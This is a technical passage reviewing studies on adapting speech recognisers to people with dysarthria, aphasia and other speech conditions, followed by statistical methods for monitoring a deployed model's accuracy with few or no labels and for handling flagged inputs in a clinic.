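Tobin, Tomanek and Venugopalan (2024), in *Towards a Single ASR Model That Generalizes to Disordered Speech*, added 1,158 hours of disordered speech from 1,246 people to the roughly 100,000 hours of transcribed speech that Google used to train a large recogniser. They varied how often training drew on the added recordings and tested the recogniser on 199 new speakers saying new phrases.

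| Sampling weight of the added speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Typical US English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 29.5% | 48.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.1 | 7.3% | 19.6% | 31.3% | 13.5% |
| 10 | 15.1% | 29.8% | 42.6% | 13.6% |

Giving the added recordings a weight of 0.1 in training cut errors by about a third at every level of severity, without reducing accuracy on typical speech. At a weight of 10, the recordings dominated training, and the recogniser made more errors on mildly affected speakers than it had before. The best version also made 26% fewer errors on unscripted conversation by 29 people, which is closer to real use than reading prompts.

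Keeping typical speech in the training mix seems to preserve a recogniser's performance on typical speech. *Speech Recognition With LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a mix of 30% disordered and 70% typical speech worked well on both kinds, while a model trained on either kind alone did extremely badly on the other.

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition in which 22 outside teams worked with less data, 290 hours of training recordings supplied by the organisers. The hidden test used new speakers and new sentences. The best team reached a WER of 8.11% and the runner-up 10.03%, compared with 17.82% for the baseline, an unadapted Whisper large-v2. Only 12 of the 22 teams beat the baseline, so having the recordings does not guarantee an improvement. The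 winners cut long recordings into sentences, fine-tuned Parakeet, and averaged the parameters of several saved versions of the model. Nguyen and colleagues also chose Parakeet for their later challenge entry.

The 8.11% WER mainly reflects results for people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied about three quarters of the recordings. Among them, the winning system's WER averaged 9.6% per speaker with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some speakers must have had far higher error rates. Speakers with ALS averaged 5.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The test had too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a stroke for the organisers to report separate results.

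### Adapters generated for each recording

Ordinary fine-tuning makes the same changes for everyone. In *Hypernetworks for Personalizing ASR to Atypical Speech*, Müller-Eberstein, Yee and colleagues (2024) instead trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce small LoRA matrices for each recording. Whisper's encoder turns the recording into a summary that reflects the speaker's pronunciation and, to some extent, their condition. The hypernetwork converts this summary into matrices $A$ and $B$, which adjust Whisper's decoder for that recording only. The speaker provides no transcripts or diagnosis.

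The researchers trained the system on people who stutter, people with Parkinson's disease and people with dysarthria, mostly caused by cerebral palsy. Across new speakers from all three groups, the median word error rate was 16.2% without adaptation, 5.5% with one shared set of LoRA matrices and 4.0% with generated matrices. Fine-tuning the whole model reduced it further, to 2.1%.

For severe dysarthria, the median error rates were 100% without adaptation, 83.3% with shared matrices and 58.3% with generated matrices. Fine-tuning the whole model brought the median to zero, but half the results spanned a range of 67 percentage points. Even the zero median is weak evidence of how the model would perform on open dictation, because all the speakers with dysarthria read the same 51 phrases, and the training data therefore included other people reading every test phrase.

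### One recording or a few examples

Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning*, cloned the voices of TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers from one sentence each, about seven seconds long. They then generated 15 hours of training speech in those voices, using sentences from audiobooks. Whisper-medium's word error rate on the speakers' real recordings was 31.6% before fine-tuning, 26.0% after fine-tuning on the cloned speech and 24.4% after fine-tuning on real speech.

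Cloned speech gave a lower word error rate (WER) than real speech for the three moderately to severely affected speakers (40.0% against 42.2%), but it raised the WER of the one moderately affected speaker from 23.8% to 33.3%. More cloned speech did not help. The 26.0% figure is the best result from eight amounts between 5 and 50 hours, all scored on the same recordings, so it may be slightly optimistic.

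Another approach puts examples of each user's speech in the recogniser's prompt instead of changing the recogniser itself. In *The Universal Personalizer*, Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to transcribe recordings both without examples and after receiving ten recordings by the same speaker with their transcripts. The trained model can take examples from any new user without further changes to its parameters.

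With no examples, the model's word error rate on new speakers from Google's Euphonia collection was 16.3%. Five examples from the speaker lowered it to 11.3%, ten to 10.2% and nineteen to 9.5%. Five examples from a different speaker raised it to 18.8%, so the model was using the speaker's own pronunciation, unlike the models that responded equally to true and false clinical profiles. A clinic that confused two patients' files would therefore get worse transcriptions than one that supplied no examples.

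The choice of sentences hardly mattered. A varied selection gave 11.0%, and the sentences on which the model had performed worst gave 11.4%. Examples worded like the sentence to be transcribed gave 9.9%, but choosing them requires knowing that sentence in advance.

Agarwal and colleagues report a word error rate of 5.3% on the first test set of the 2025 challenge, compared with 5.97% for the winning team. On the second, their rate was 9.5% and the winning team's was 8.1%. The comparison isn't quite equal, because their model received ten transcribed recordings from each test speaker and the winning team's did not. They also describe the first set as having about 17,000 recordings, whereas the challenge scored only the 7,601 whose sentences were absent from the training data. If their set includes sentences that also appear in the training data, the 5.3% is too low for a fair comparison.

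### A personal model in one stage or two

A personal model is a recogniser fine-tuned on one person's transcribed speech. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (Tomanek, Beaufays and colleagues, 2021) found that fine-tuning on only 50 short phrases per person cut the word error rate (WER) of 100 speakers by a median of 71%. The success rate of home-automation commands rose from 40% to 81%. Personal models can also make fewer errors than much larger shared ones. On a set of recordings that Tobin and colleagues used for comparison, small personal models had a WER of 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the large shared model. Agarwal and colleagues' prompted Gemini had a WER of 13.9% on a similar set after nineteen examples.

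Training a recogniser first on speech from other people with similar conditions can reduce the number of recordings needed from each user. *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) reports a word error rate of 36.4% with this first stage and 128 recordings per person, compared with 37.0% without it and 256 recordings per person.

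In *Two-Stage Adaptation for Non-Normative Speech Recognition*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on Whisper large-v3 and Qwen3-ASR. They used AphasiaBank, which contains conversations, and UA-Speech, in which 16 people with dysarthria say single words. From each collection, they chose the tenth of speakers with the most recordings as targets for personal models, which gave 46 people in AphasiaBank but only two in UA-Speech. The first stage trained the models on the other speakers' recordings. For aphasia, the researchers kept only recordings that contained mispronunciations and dropped those with words of the wrong meaning, which left 7.67 hours of training speech. The second stage trained a personal model on each target speaker's own recordings. For comparison, they skipped the first stage and trained the original model directly on the same personal recordings.

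The table gives the WER on recordings of the target speakers that the researchers kept out of training.

| Recogniser and speakers | No adaptation | Other speakers only | Other speakers, then the person | The person only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, dysarthria (2 people) | 153.3% | 78.6% | 58.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR, dysarthria (2 people) | 119.5% | 72.4% | 56.6% | 100.2% |
| Whisper, aphasia (46 people) | 29.4% | 23.9% | 18.1% | 20.1% |
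| Qwen3-ASR, aphasia (46 people) | 23.0% | 20.3% | 18.8% | 24.0% |

Adapting the models in two stages gave the lowest word error rate (WER) in every row. The evidence is strongest for aphasia, where the first stage improved the personal model of 34 out of 44 people with Whisper (leaving out ties) and 41 out of 46 with Qwen3-ASR. The median gain was modest, at 0.8 points for Whisper and 2.7 for Qwen3-ASR. Training Qwen3-ASR directly on the person's speech, without the first stage, made it slightly worse than no adaptation.

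The method helped both speakers with dysarthria, but two people are too few to establish how often it works. Even their best models got more than half the words wrong. The first stage lowered Whisper's final word error rate by 9.5 points, but lowered the character error rate by only 1.2.

The first stage alone cut Whisper's WER on UA-Speech from 113.34% to 37.08%, and Qwen3-ASR's from 78.38% to 34.81%. Rates can easily exceed 100% here because each reference is a single word. These results apparently come from speakers the models had trained on, since the training used every speaker in the group tested. Results for the two people left out of the first stage are a better guide to performance on a new patient, and for them Whisper's WER fell only to 78.6%.

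Jiang and colleagues also measured what adaptation did to typical speech. The next table gives the WER on TED-LIUM, a collection of public talks.

| Recogniser and training speech | No adaptation | Other speakers only | Other speakers, then the person | The person only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, dysarthria | 4.00% | 4.56% | 4.92% | 4.22% |
| Qwen3-ASR, dysarthria | 2.31% | 14.61% | 13.24% | 2.78% |
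| Whisper, aphasia | 4.00% | 2.87% | 3.14% | 3.08% |
| Qwen3-ASR, aphasia | 2.31% | 5.21% | 6.75% | 2.55% |

Whisper improved on the talks after training on aphasic speech, but Qwen3-ASR made six times as many errors on them after training on dysarthric speech. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the increase came from training on single-word recordings, which differ more from ordinary speech than conversations do. The character error rate supports this, because it rose almost as much as the word error rate, from 1.21% to 13.08%, as one would expect if the model had started to drop or add whole stretches of text. Training on single words could well teach a model to stop early. On FLEURS, a collection of shorter and more varied recordings, every adapted version of both recognisers did at least slightly worse than the original.

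### Personal models in daily use

*Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (Huber, Kernahan and Waibel, 2026) describes work with one German speaker whose dysarthria was caused by a viral brain disease. The speaker read fairy tales aloud at home for 92 hours, with long breaks. The researchers fine-tuned Whisper on these recordings and put it in a phone app with one large button. The app displays the transcript, can read it aloud to a listener, and lets the speaker correct mistakes. The corrections supplied another 8.8 hours of speech from everyday use.

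On new passages of the fairy tales, the WER fell from 128.4% to 15.8% with 1.4 hours of training speech, to 10.7% with 22.5 hours and to 9.7% with all the recordings. On everyday speech, it fell from 109.7% to 38.0% with 1.4 hours and to 16.1% with 22.5 hours. Someone who tested only on the fairy tales might have stopped recording after 1.4 hours, when the recogniser still got more than a third of everyday words wrong.

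After adaptation on all the read speech, the model's word error rate on everyday speech was 7.8%. The true rate is probably higher, because the reference transcripts began as the adapted model's own output, and any error the speaker left uncorrected would count as right. LoRA gave 15 to 39% more errors than fine-tuning the whole model, and Qwen3-ASR did worse than Whisper. The speaker reported feeling more confident talking to people. The app needs an internet connection because the model runs on a server.

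Adaptation can work with far less than ninety hours of speech. Paulo Condado, a researcher with cerebral palsy, built his own recogniser for European Portuguese, described in *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026). He recorded 765 passages, totalling 3 hours and 22 minutes, and used them to fine-tune Whisper large-v3 with LoRA on his desktop computer. His colleague Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing the training text, and Condado recorded them on a different day. Fine-tuning reduced the word error rate on these sentences from 30.4% to 12.4%.

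Condado now uses the model through a phone app that speaks his words in a synthetic voice, on average 1.85 seconds after he finishes. The recordings go only to a computer he controls, which matters to him because they reveal a health condition. He and Lobo note that recognition is noticeably worse in noisy places, because all the training speech was recorded in a quiet office. Condado is a programmer, and nobody has yet shown that other patients or their families could repeat the work without programming skills.

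### Tests on other conditions and collections

A clinic's patients will rarely match the people in a provider's training data. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested such a mismatch by training their hypernetwork only on people with Parkinson's disease, then using it for people who stutter and people with dysarthria. For stuttering, it cut the median word error rate (WER) from 19.3% to zero, as good as training on all three groups. For dysarthria, the median was 24.3%, compared with 33.3% without adaptation and 8.3% after training on all three. They suggest that mild and moderate stuttering sounds more like typical speech than dysarthria does.

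Gains can also disappear when a model is tested on a different collection of recordings, even if the speakers have the same condition. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper models on TORGO, then tested them on 500 recordings from the Speech Accessibility Project. Fine-tuning on real speech had cut the WER on TORGO by 7 points, but it barely changed the WER on the new collection (14.5% before, 14.4% after). The model trained on cloned voices reached 12.8%, perhaps because its training sentences were more varied. The gain was largest for speakers with cerebral palsy, whose WER fell from 54.7% to 41.6%. Seven of the eight people whose voices the researchers had cloned had this condition. Training on cloned voices also gave the lowest WER for Parkinson's disease (9.9%), but for ALS it did slightly worse than training on real speech.

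Training on larger collections transfers better to speech from other collections. When Agarwal and colleagues trained on Euphonia alone, the word error rate on a Speech Accessibility Project test set fell from 28.1% to 17.8% without any examples in the prompt. Adding training data from that project lowered it to 11.5%, so Euphonia alone had provided about three fifths of the total improvement.

### One shared model or separate ones

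An operator can give every caller the same adapted model, or route callers to separate models for typical speech, for particular conditions or for individuals.

The main risk of a shared model is that its average accuracy can hide losses for some speakers. Typical speakers may lose accuracy, as they would with the Qwen3-ASR model trained on dysarthric words, and speakers with rare or severe conditions may gain little because the training data contain so few examples. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained LoRA matrices for all three groups together and for each group alone. For severe dysarthria, the median WER was 83.3% with the shared matrices and 50.0% with those trained only on dysarthria. But when they fine-tuned the whole model, speakers with Parkinson's disease did slightly better with the shared version (4.4%) than with the version trained only on their group (5.2%).

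Routing avoids these conflicts but can send people to the wrong model. In the earlier example of 10,000 callers, of whom 100 have dysarthria, the detector would send 93 of the 100 to the dysarthria model, along with 693 typical speakers. If that model were the adapted Qwen3-ASR and the calls resembled the recorded talks, the WER for those 693 people would rise from about 2% to about 15%. The seven callers the detector missed would stay with a recogniser that can't transcribe their speech. Giving everyone the adapted model would be worse, because the WER would rise for all 9,900 typical speakers. With a shared model like the one Tobin and colleagues trained, typical speakers would lose no accuracy and nobody would need a detector.

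A shared model with plenty of typical speech in its training data is therefore the better default. It will still fail some people, and Tobin and colleagues expect that a personal model may work better for severely affected speakers and for those who need high accuracy in medical or technical work. A clinic can try prompted examples with these patients first, because five sentences take little time to record, and ask for hours of recording only if that isn't enough.

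Unlike a telephone service, the clinic also knows who its patients are and doesn't have to guess from their voices. It can attach a personal model to the patient's account and let the patient switch it off. Moure and colleagues likewise argue that clinical information should be optional and under the user's control. Switching the model off also helps when a relative or carer uses the same device, or when the patient's speech has changed since the recordings. Such changes are likely with progressive conditions, and the patient may then have to record again with less stamina than the first time.

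## Monitoring accuracy over time when few labels arrive

A recogniser that passes every test before deployment can still get worse in use. A patient's speech may deteriorate, the clinic may buy new microphones, or the provider may update the model without notice. Staff could measure the error rate exactly by transcribing every recording, but that would make the recogniser unnecessary. A monitor therefore has to work with few labels (here, correct transcripts) or none. Other fields have the same problem. For example, a hospital that predicts admissions over the coming year has to wait a year to learn whether it was right.

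### Changed inputs and rising error

Some monitors test whether the inputs have changed, and others test whether the system makes more mistakes. Input tests are popular because they need no labels, but many changes in the inputs cause no extra mistakes. With enough data, these tests will also detect trivial changes. If the share of recordings made on mobile phones rises from 50% to 51%, a test on 100,000 recordings will flag the difference, even if the recogniser handles all phones equally well.

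Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful shifts from benign ones. They trained a network on handwritten digits, then blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the frame. All three changes are easy to see, but only moving the digits, which looks the least serious to a person, consistently raised the error rate by more than the allowed 10 percentage points.

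Clalit Health Services, an Israeli provider, uses a model to choose which chronic patients nurses should contact first. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitor flagged a change in one of the model's 48 inputs, a blood enzyme called LDH. The laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March. In a simulation of the following 18 months, the new readings moved the predicted risk by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. The alarm was correct, and Clalit needed to know about the change because a similar one in a more important input could have done real damage. But Noori and colleagues did not measure whether the model's predictions became less accurate.

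Input tests can also miss harmful changes. They cannot detect a pure concept shift, in which the correct labels change but the inputs stay the same, as when a speaker's "tea" comes to mean "sea". *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which examines models for tabular data, simulated this by reassigning the correct labels. Accuracy collapsed, but the shift detector's output stayed at its usual level.

Input tests are still worth running, because some of the changes they find matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) simulated the deployment of a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records from seven Toronto hospitals. Their label-free test detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, and the model's predictions for patients with respiratory disease became markedly worse afterwards. It detected no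 shift when two other hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a different blood test used to diagnose heart attacks.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing whether a detected change is harmful by reproducing it in older data that already have labels and measuring the model's error there. The tester must first determine whether the population changed or a fault corrupted the data, because the two can look alike.

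### The risk monitor

Podkopaev and Ramdas's own method, the risk monitor, tracks the error directly. It needs labels for at least some inputs, though they may arrive late. Let $R_k$ be the system's expected error at step $k$. The monitor tracks the running average since it started:

$$\bar{R}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} R_k$$

Nobody knows this average exactly, so the monitor computes a lower confidence bound $L_t$ from the errors observed so far. It also needs an upper confidence bound $U_0$ on the original error, because a system may have been lucky in its original test. With a tolerance $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ for the increase that the operator is willing to accept, it raises an alarm when

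$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

Suppose a system got 10% of its original test examples wrong, the upper bound on that error rate is 12%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The alarm limit is then 17%. If the running error is 20% with a margin of 4 points, its lower bound is 16%, which is below the limit, so the monitor does not raise an alarm. The margin shrinks as more labels arrive, and if the running error stays at 20%, the monitor raises an alarm once the margin falls below 3 points.

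An ordinary confidence bound is valid for one check at a time chosen in advance, but an operator checks a monitor again and again. A clinic that tests each week's new recordings separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Checking a running average repeatedly causes the same problem, although more slowly because successive averages share most of their data. The lower bound must therefore hold at all times at once:

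$$P\left(\text{there is any } t \text{ with } L_t > \bar{R}_t\right) \le \alpha_{\text{test}}$$

If the upper bound on the original error fails with probability at most $\alpha_{\text{source}}$, the chance that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most $\alpha_{\text{test}} + \alpha_{\text{source}}$, however long it runs.

Dividing the permitted false alarm rate among separate checks would also be valid, but it wastes data. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, each check gets half the rate of the one before. If the total is 10%, the tenth check gets about 0.01%, so only very strong evidence could trigger it. Their bound, called a confidence sequence, makes better use of the overlap between checks, though it is somewhat wider than an ordinary bound at any single moment.

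The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how quickly the monitor will detect a real problem. It requires an error measure with a maximum, so the clinic has to cap the word error rate at 100% or count transcripts as acceptable or unacceptable. It also requires independent inputs, and fifty recordings by one patient are not independent.

### Using uncertainty in place of labels

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the risk monitor to models that adapt during use and receive no labels. It builds on *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), which assumes a fixed model. The extended monitor tracks the model's uncertainty instead of its error. Uncertainty is defined as $u = 1 - \max_k p_k$, where $\max_k p_k$ is the softmax score used to detect single unfamiliar inputs.

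Their monitor counts how many inputs have an uncertainty above a threshold $\lambda$, then subtracts an allowance for uncertain answers that are nevertheless right:

$$\bar{R}_t \;\ge\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} P_k(u_k > \lambda_k) \;-\; P_0(u_0 > \lambda_0 \text{ and the answer is right})$$

The subtracted term comes from labelled examples of the original data, called the calibration set. Suppose the model is uncertain about 15% of this set, made up of 8% that it gets wrong and 7% that it gets right. If it later becomes uncertain about 40% of live inputs, the monitor subtracts the 7% and estimates that at least 33% of the model's live answers are wrong. The monitor then applies a confidence margin and compares the result with the alarm limit.

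Methods such as Tent raise a model's confidence, so a fixed threshold would flag fewer and fewer inputs. Schirmer and colleagues therefore rerun the adapted model on the calibration set after every update and choose the threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

The experiments used 1,000 labelled calibration examples, a tolerance of 0.05 and a total false alarm probability of 0.2. The table shows the results for four adaptation methods, including Tent and SAR.

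| Test images | Change since training | Did the error pass the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | None | No | None |
| ImageNet photographs with severe noise | Sudden and strong | Yes | In under 25 steps |
| School portraits | Training images from 1930–1969, test images from 1970–2013 | Yes | Similar to severe noise |
| Satellite images | Training images from 2002–2014, test images from 2015–2017 | No, though it rose steadily | None |

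Each step in the noise test was a batch of 32 images, so the alarm came within 800 images. In a separate test with gradually increasing noise, the label-free bound stayed close to the one computed with labels.

The lack of an alarm on the satellite images depends partly on where the alarm limit lies. Schirmer and colleagues' formula puts the upper bound on the original error about 6 points above the measured error ($\sqrt{\ln(1/0.025)/1000}$). With the tolerance added, the error can rise by 11 points before it reaches the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas used a tighter kind of bound, which gave a margin of about 2.5 points for 1,000 examples in one of their simulations. Schirmer and colleagues also report that cutting the calibration set to 100 examples hardly moved the upper bound. That is hard to reconcile with their formula, which would give a margin of 19 points. An operator should calculate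 this margin before deciding how many calibration examples to label.

The monitor also detected model collapse shortly after it occurred. Schirmer and colleagues caused the collapse by running Tent with a very high learning rate on mildly noisy images, and raised the tolerance to 0.2 so that the noise alone would not trigger the alarm. The monitor could have missed the collapse because it relies on the failed model's outputs, but recalibration probably prevented this. A collapsed model also gets almost all the calibration examples wrong, so the best threshold marks nearly every input as an error. An operator who has a calibration set can therefore watch for collapse more simply by checking the adapted model's accuracy on that set.

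The alarm failed on severe noise with T3A and STAD, two methods that adapt only a model's last layer. Both rescale that layer at every step, so at first the uncertainty is nearly the same for all inputs and barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Replacing uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype, a typical example of each class, gave a tighter bound. With other methods, the energy score did worse than uncertainty, which Schirmer and colleagues attribute to its focus on unfamiliar inputs rather than errors.

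### The assumption behind the label-free alarm

The label-free bound is valid only if uncertain but correct answers do not become too common. Their share of live inputs must not exceed their share of the calibration set plus the share of live inputs that the model gets confidently wrong. Suppose a new microphone makes a recogniser uncertain about 40% of recordings. It still transcribes three quarters of those correctly and gets another 2% of all recordings confidently wrong, so the true error is 12%. The monitor subtracts from the 40% only the 7% of answers that were uncertain but correct in the calibration set, so it calculates an error of at least 33% and raises a false alarm.

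Nobody can check this assumption without labels for the live inputs. In the experiments, where labels were available, it usually held apart from slight violations at the start of some streams. But a model that did not adapt at all violated the assumption throughout on severe noise, because its threshold stayed fixed. A clinic with an ordinary, unchanging recogniser therefore can't rely on this version of the monitor.

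Confident mistakes cause the opposite problem. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40% and all the new mistakes are confident, the model is still uncertain about only 15% of inputs. The monitor's lower bound on the error rate is then 8%, which is correct but too low to reveal the increase. A patient group whose speech produces transcripts like "what Apple trained at" could raise the error rate in this way.

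Noori and colleagues found a similar failure in BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. The older a patient's last laboratory results were, the lower the risk that BEACON predicted. Even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average prediction fell from 0.18 when the results were less than two hours old to 0.01 when they were more than 22 hours old. BEACON had apparently learned to associate recent tests with risk, because doctors order tests when they are worried. A monitor based on uncertainty would not have flagged these low predictions. Earlier evaluations of BEACON had found only a minor effect because they left out times when key measurements were missing. The hospital's records of patients' later outcomes revealed the failure.

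*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that some other label-free methods for estimating error assume it will be higher in use than in training, so they also react to harmless shifts. Operators of commercial products may not even have the model's probabilities. For that situation, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, used a separate group of models to judge how far to trust a product that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A clinic could similarly run a second recogniser and count disagreements, though it would miss errors that both recognisers make.

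### When the running average reacts too slowly

A long record of good performance delays the alarm. Suppose the system from the earlier example, with an alarm limit of 17%, has handled 10,000 inputs at an error rate of 10%. The rate then jumps to 30%. After $n$ more inputs, the running average is

$$\frac{1{,}000 + 0.3n}{10{,}000 + n}$$

which passes 17% only when $n$ reaches about 5,400. By then the system has made about 1,600 errors since the jump, instead of the 540 it would have made at the old rate. The alarm comes later still, because the lower bound has to pass the limit and not just the average. Perfect labels for every input would not remove this delay.

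If the clinic had started a new monitor just before the jump, the running average would have been near 30%, and the alarm would probably have come within a few hundred inputs. A clinic can fix this by starting a new monitor every month. The false alarm probabilities then add up, so a clinic that allows 1% for each monitor has at most a 12% chance of a false alarm in a year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a more thorough remedy, which starts a new test at every input and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes that false alarms are at least $1/\delta$ inputs apart on average, where $\delta$ is the false alarm probability of each test. With $\delta = 0.2$, that is only five inputs. To guarantee an average of 10,000, each test needs a $\delta$ of 0.0001, which makes it slower to react.

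### When a small group's errors disappear in the average

If the error rate for 2% of users rises from 5% to 60% and stays at 5% for everyone else, the overall rate rises by only 1.1 points, to 6.1%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor will never raise an alarm, however many labels it receives. The clinic needs a separate monitor for each group it cares about, such as patients with severe dysarthria or aphasia.

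Published accounts of monitoring in everyday clinical use are scarce, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, but Noori and colleagues describe a model that made a large error for a small group. Between May and December 2025, they logged 2.9 million of its predictions about whether patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York would miss their appointments. Labels were easy to obtain because the hospitals soon knew who came. The model predicted that 31.7% of patients with evening appointments would not attend, but 58.5% did not. At all other times, its predicted rates of missed appointments were 5 to 13 percentage points too high.

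Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so this error changed the overall predicted rate by about 0.02 points, and in the opposite direction from the model's usual error, which no overall average could have revealed. The evening clinics also had different patients, with 42.2% of their appointments for women's health, compared with 5.9% at other times. The gap may have existed since the model's first day in use. If so, a monitor that detects only increases would have missed it even with a separate count for evenings. Operators should therefore also compare each group's error with a fixed limit.

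Separate monitors produce erratic figures when the groups are small. In Bern, Noori and colleagues compared how well BEACON predicted circulatory failure in men and women over successive 18-day periods. In early February 2026, a statistic that accumulates the differences between the two groups reached 0.231, just above the warning level of 0.225, and then fell again. Because only 64 of the 212 patients were women, the researchers think the spike probably reflected small numbers in some periods rather than a lasting change. The clinic must also divide its false alarm allowance among the groups. With ten groups and a total allowance of 0.2, each monitor gets 0.02 and so needs more evidence before it raises an alarm.

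### Labelling a small random sample

A few labels can replace much of this inference. If staff transcribe 100 random recordings from the past week and find 30 that the recogniser got wrong, the 95% interval for its error rate is about 22% to 40%. At the old rate they would have found about 10 errors, with an interval of 6% to 17%. One small sample is enough to detect the jump that the running average showed only after 5,400 inputs. If the clinic repeats the check every week, it should feed the results into a risk monitor so that repeated checking does not produce false alarms. Staff should transcribe the sample without seeing the recogniser's output so that they do not overlook its errors.

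The sample has to be random. Complaints and corrections come mainly from users who notice an error and report it. Transcripts that the clinic reviews because of their low confidence contain no confident mistakes. Even routine medical labels can depend on the model. In Bern, doctors ordered a blood test within four hours of 74% of BEACON's alarms, compared with 60% at other times, so there were more measurements where the model had already flagged a risk. For software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the images that the software has called normal. It warns that reports of harm would probably not be enough, because hospitals report few incidents with medical devices.

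A small set of labels can correct an estimate made without them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a risk monitor on prediction-powered inference, which estimates the error on every input and then uses a labelled sample to correct the estimate. Suppose the error rate estimated from a model's uncertainty is 12% over 10,000 recordings. For 100 randomly chosen recordings, the estimate is 13%, but staff find errors in 31%. The correction is 18 points, which gives an overall estimate of 30%. If the uncertainty tracks the errors closely, the correction varies little from sample to sample, and the result is more precise than an estimate from the 100 labels alone. The clinic can also use these labels to count uncertain but correct answers and confident mistakes, which tests the assumption that Schirmer and colleagues had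 to make.

A random sample of 100 recordings will contain about two from a group that makes up 2% of users. The clinic should draw extra recordings from such groups, from different speakers where it can, and give each of these recordings less weight when it computes the overall error rate. Twenty transcripts are enough for staff to notice a very large change. At an error rate of 5%, they would expect one bad transcript, and the chance of finding five or more is about 0.3%. At 60%, they would expect twelve and would almost certainly find at least five.

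## Responding to a flagged input and warning the operator

An operator usually has days to investigate a monitor's alarm, which concerns many inputs, but when a detector flags a single recording, somebody is waiting for the transcript. The clinic can ask the patient to speak again, try another recogniser, show the transcript with a warning, pass the recording to staff, or withhold the transcript.

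### Five responses

Asking for the input again works when the cause is temporary. If a lorry drove past during the first recording, the second will probably be clean, and the system can also suggest a remedy, such as holding the phone closer. But a patient with severe dysarthria will make much the same sounds the second time. Fatigue may make later attempts harder to recognise, so one repeat is a sensible limit.

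Another model can help if it suits the input better, such as a recogniser personalised to the patient. The clinic can also run two recognisers and look for words where they disagree, but this misses any error that both make.

Showing the answer with a warning causes the least delay. It suits a draft letter that a doctor will read before signing. It is a poor choice when the reader can't check the answer, for example because the service has already deleted the recording.

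A person can correct errors that no available model would find, but the patient has to wait for the correction. Staff need the recording, time to listen and some experience listening to the speaker, since strangers also mishear dysarthric speech.

A system should stop when a wrong output would do more harm than no output and nobody can check it in time. For example, a voice-controlled infusion pump shouldn't guess whether a nurse said "fifteen" or "fifty". However, stopping is safe only if somebody can take over. A car on a motorway still needs someone to steer it after the system stops.

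### Coverage and the error rate on answered inputs

An operator that withholds some answers needs two figures to judge the result. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers by itself. The other figure is the error rate on those answered inputs:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{answered inputs}}{\text{all inputs}}, \qquad \text{error rate on answered inputs} = \frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{\text{answered inputs}}$$

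Suppose a recogniser gets 100 of 1,000 recordings wrong, and the clinic passes 200 to staff, including 60 of those 100. The recogniser answers the other 800, so coverage is 80%, and the error rate on answered inputs is 40/800, or 5%, instead of 10%. If the clinic had picked the 200 at random, the error rate would have stayed at about 10%.

If errors are counted as a share of all inputs, a system can appear to improve just by answering fewer of them. The combined checks that Dario and colleagues tested on runway images cut errors from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but they also discarded correct answers on 31.1%. The system therefore answered only 59.2% of the images and got 17.7% of those wrong. Discarding the same number of images at random would have cut errors to 12.0% of all images, so the checks did only slightly better than chance.

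Average coverage can also hide a group that the system hardly serves. If 50 of the 1,000 recordings come from people with severe dysarthria, 80% coverage could mean that the recogniser answers 790 of the other 950 recordings but only 10 of those 50. The error rate on answered inputs might look excellent because the system answers few recordings from the people whose speech it recognises least accurately. Operators should therefore report coverage for each group, and the waiting time for inputs that go to staff.

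### When a review is worth its cost

Let $q$ be the chance that an answer is wrong. Suppose that an uncorrected error costs 50 units, in money or minutes of staff time, and a review costs 2. Using the answer without a review costs $50q$ on average. If the reviewer always finds the right answer, a review costs 2 in every case. The clinic should review whenever

$$50q > 2, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{2}{50} = 4\%$$

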